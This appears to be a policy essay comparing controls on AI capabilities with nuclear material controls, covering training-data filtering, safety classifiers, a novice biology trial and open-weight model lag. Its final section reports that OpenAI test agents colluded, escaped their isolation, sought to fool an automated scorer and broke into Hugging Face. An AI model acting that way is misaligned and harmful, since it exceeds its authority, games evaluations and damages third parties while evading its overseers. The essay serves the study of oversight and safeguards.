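| Necessary | Partly, since users can supply the information later | Yes, for anyone who wants to run the model privately | For training a leading model, not for running one | For many biological weapons, not for cyberattacks |
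| Scarce | Rarely, since much of it is public | Only while the developer keeps them secret | Yes | Partly |
| Hard to make | No | Very hard to train, trivial to copy | Yes | Partly |
| Detectable | Poorly | Poorly | Well, since they use so much electricity | Mainly when a customer places an order |
| Countable | Poorly | No | Fairly well | Poorly, since living material multiplies |
| Little needed by ordinary users | In some fields | No | No | Only the dangerous sequences |

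Accounting helps to protect plutonium because a stock check can show that 8 kg is missing. It can't protect model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The weights of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Leading models are much larger, but a thief could still carry them on ordinary disk drives.

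Training an advanced AI model takes large computing clusters, which are scarce and hard to hide, but running one takes far less computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several models attack a simulated corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far. Controls on clusters can therefore limit who creates a dangerous capability, but they do little to limit who uses it afterwards.

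Synthetic DNA is the closest match for fissile material, because suppliers can check orders against known dangerous sequences and refuse those that match, and most customers would never notice. But even a tiny sample of DNA can be dangerous, since a biologist can copy it or grow more of a virus, while a bomb maker who steals a gram of plutonium still needs several kilograms more. Some dangerous organisms also exist in nature.

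### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Governments can't make published biology papers scarce, but a developer can choose its own model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering that data would keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others.

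The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase, the keywords flagged 9.4% of documents, and a milder version of the filter used a small AI classifier to review them. The classifier judged nearly half of them harmless, so keywords alone removed almost as much harmless text as dangerous text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

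The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. They had to discard many questions first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

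Filtering also held up against retraining. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, which usually quickly removes safeguards that developers added after the original training. The filtered models withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the study's other safeguards could.

This is a much smaller barrier than the one between reactor fuel and bomb material. The retraining used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, while a country that starts with uranium enriched to 5% still has 29% of the enrichment work left. The study doesn't show whether the filtered models would resist retraining on ten or a hundred times more text. It also used models far smaller than the leading ones and tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or carry out a project.

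A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A further safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination they tried resisted every attack. They suggest that a company offering a hosted model could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library only when a trusted user needs it. That would come close to the nuclear arrangement, with a general model for everyone and the dangerous part in a guarded store. It would work only for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere because, as the researchers point out, a person could otherwise look it up without the model.

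Later studies have tried to reduce how much useful knowledge ordinary users lose to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia. Its weak filter dropped only articles classified as biology, while its strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer choosing between them has to leave some dangerous knowledge in or take useful knowledge out. The paper's alternative to filtering steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can later erase. This method kept more useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of biology removed.

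Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual passages from training data instead of whole documents, because dangerous details often appear in otherwise harmless text. According to *DETER* (2026), a November paper on making models resistant to tampering, the method worked better in larger models and tolerated some labelling mistakes, but worked less well when developers started it late in training. A developer that wants this kind of separation therefore has to plan for it before building the model.

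These methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. A model can help most office workers without detailed knowledge of virology. But writing software requires an understanding of how it fails, so removing that knowledge would make a model worse at writing secure programs.

### Screening requests and answers

Companies that host their own models can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and check each conversation. Anthropic does this with classifiers trained on artificial examples, which are based on a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, reports Anthropic's results for the first version. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model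 by 23.7%.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computing. It runs a light first check on all traffic and a stronger second check on the 5.5% that looks suspicious. Anthropic ran it in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of them. *Exstill* puts the extra computing at roughly 1%.

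An average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 1% of requests come from biologists and security staff, and all the refusals fall on them:

0.05% ÷ 1% = 5% of their requests refused

That happened to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

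The safeguards failed because a victim and an attacker can submit the same code. An inspector can tell 5% uranium from 90% uranium without knowing anything about the owner, but a cybersecurity classifier often needs information about who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer vetted access, which solves this problem only if a company is approved before it needs help. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

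### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Restricting what a model says about biology is worthwhile only if its answers would help someone do the work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models now beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

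The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

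| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

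The trial can't rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested were also more than a year older than those on sale in late 2026, and Anthropic now believes its latest one could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon.

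The main barrier in this trial was practical skill, almost the reverse of the barrier to nuclear weapons, which is material. Nielsen recounts a remark by the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude bomb would be simple to make once someone had the plutonium. The novices in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, ready-made DNA fragments and unlimited attempts, and 94% of them still failed to complete the central tasks. Governments can't lock up skill as they lock up plutonium. If AI gets better at teaching it, controls on materials will matter more. The trial didn't test those controls, because participants didn't have to obtain anything themselves.

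### A lead of four to seven months

A developer can withhold an ability only until someone else releases a model that has it. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used for its investigation, came out in June 2026 and was the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested on cybersecurity when it published its July estimate. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated corporate network, where the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models.

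AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no staff defending them. Its testers didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how far open-weight models trail in biology.

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have caught up between August and November. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that they take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at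 exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attempts.

AISI calls the gap "preparation time". A few months may be enough to repair software, but a hospital can take years to replace old equipment. Restricting the leading models therefore helps most when defenders get early access and use it.

Nuclear controls last longer because every new owner has to produce or obtain more material. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where no one can monitor it. For a lasting restriction, a government would have to stop the release of dangerous open-weight models or require developers to filter them before release. It would also need other countries to do the same, since the three open-weight models in these tests come from Chinese companies.

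### The break-in at Hugging Face

Restricting access is meant to stop people who want to misuse a model, but the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, and nobody had requested it.

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents in these tests ran without the safeguards of its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models.

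Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but the investigators took no payment from the company.

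This looks more like a reactor accident than a theft of plutonium. OpenAI owned the models and had every right to run them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The operators at Chernobyl were also running a test with some safety systems switched off. There had been warnings, as there are before many industrial accidents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed them or failed to act on them. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found the same kind of activity and decided the test could continue.

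The behaviour didn't begin in cybersecurity tests either. OpenAI's technical report traces it to May, when an agent couldn't open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, another agent that lacked a protein file left a message asking other agents for it. A classifier that checked only the original requests would have detected nothing dangerous in a spreadsheet or a protein file.

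Supporters of restricting particular capabilities can reply that the harm still depended on the ability to find and combine previously unknown flaws. The agents that reached Hugging Face succeeded because they had this ability, while the agent with the spreadsheet failed to get out. A model that was as persistent but less skilled would have wasted computing time without harming anyone outside the company. On this reading, the closest nuclear comparison is an authorised operator having an accident with weapons-usable material. Nuclear regulators already plan for such accidents, because a factory that handles highly enriched uranium has to prevent an accidental chain reaction as well as theft.

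One way to test the two readings is to ask which measures would have prevented the attack.

| Measure | Would it have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|
| Letting only vetted outsiders use the model | No, because OpenAI was running it |
| Screening the original requests | No, because the tests were authorised |
| Removing the model's cyber ability | Probably, but it would also have removed what OpenAI was trying to measure |
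| Training agents to stop when a task is impossible | Probably, if the training worked reliably |
| Monitoring the agents' reasoning and actions | Probably, if staff responded to the alerts |
| Isolating the tests better | Probably |

Better isolation and monitoring are more like reactor safety measures than plutonium controls. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that running the models with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service can cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The models' ability stayed the same, which is good evidence that ability alone didn't cause the attack.

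But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 1% of 30,000 agents tried to break out, cutting the rate to 0.01% would still leave about three attempts. In July, a few successful attempts were enough to help hundreds of other agents. The remaining failures matter less if an agent can do less once it escapes, so the capability reading is right that capability determines the scale of the harm.

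The incident also gives some support to leaving ordinary AI to liability law. Hugging Face knew within days who was responsible, the damage was limited, and OpenAI could afford to pay for it. Those things might not have been true if similar agents had reached a power grid, so the case for setting rules in advance still depends on how much harm a system could do, even when nobody intends any.

OpenAI's response combines the two readings. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its Astra models use tools at all. A model's capability determines whether the rule applies, but the rule governs how OpenAI runs the model, not who may use it. If cheaper models catch up within months, a threshold that covers a few systems today will cover many ordinary ones unless OpenAI keeps raising it.
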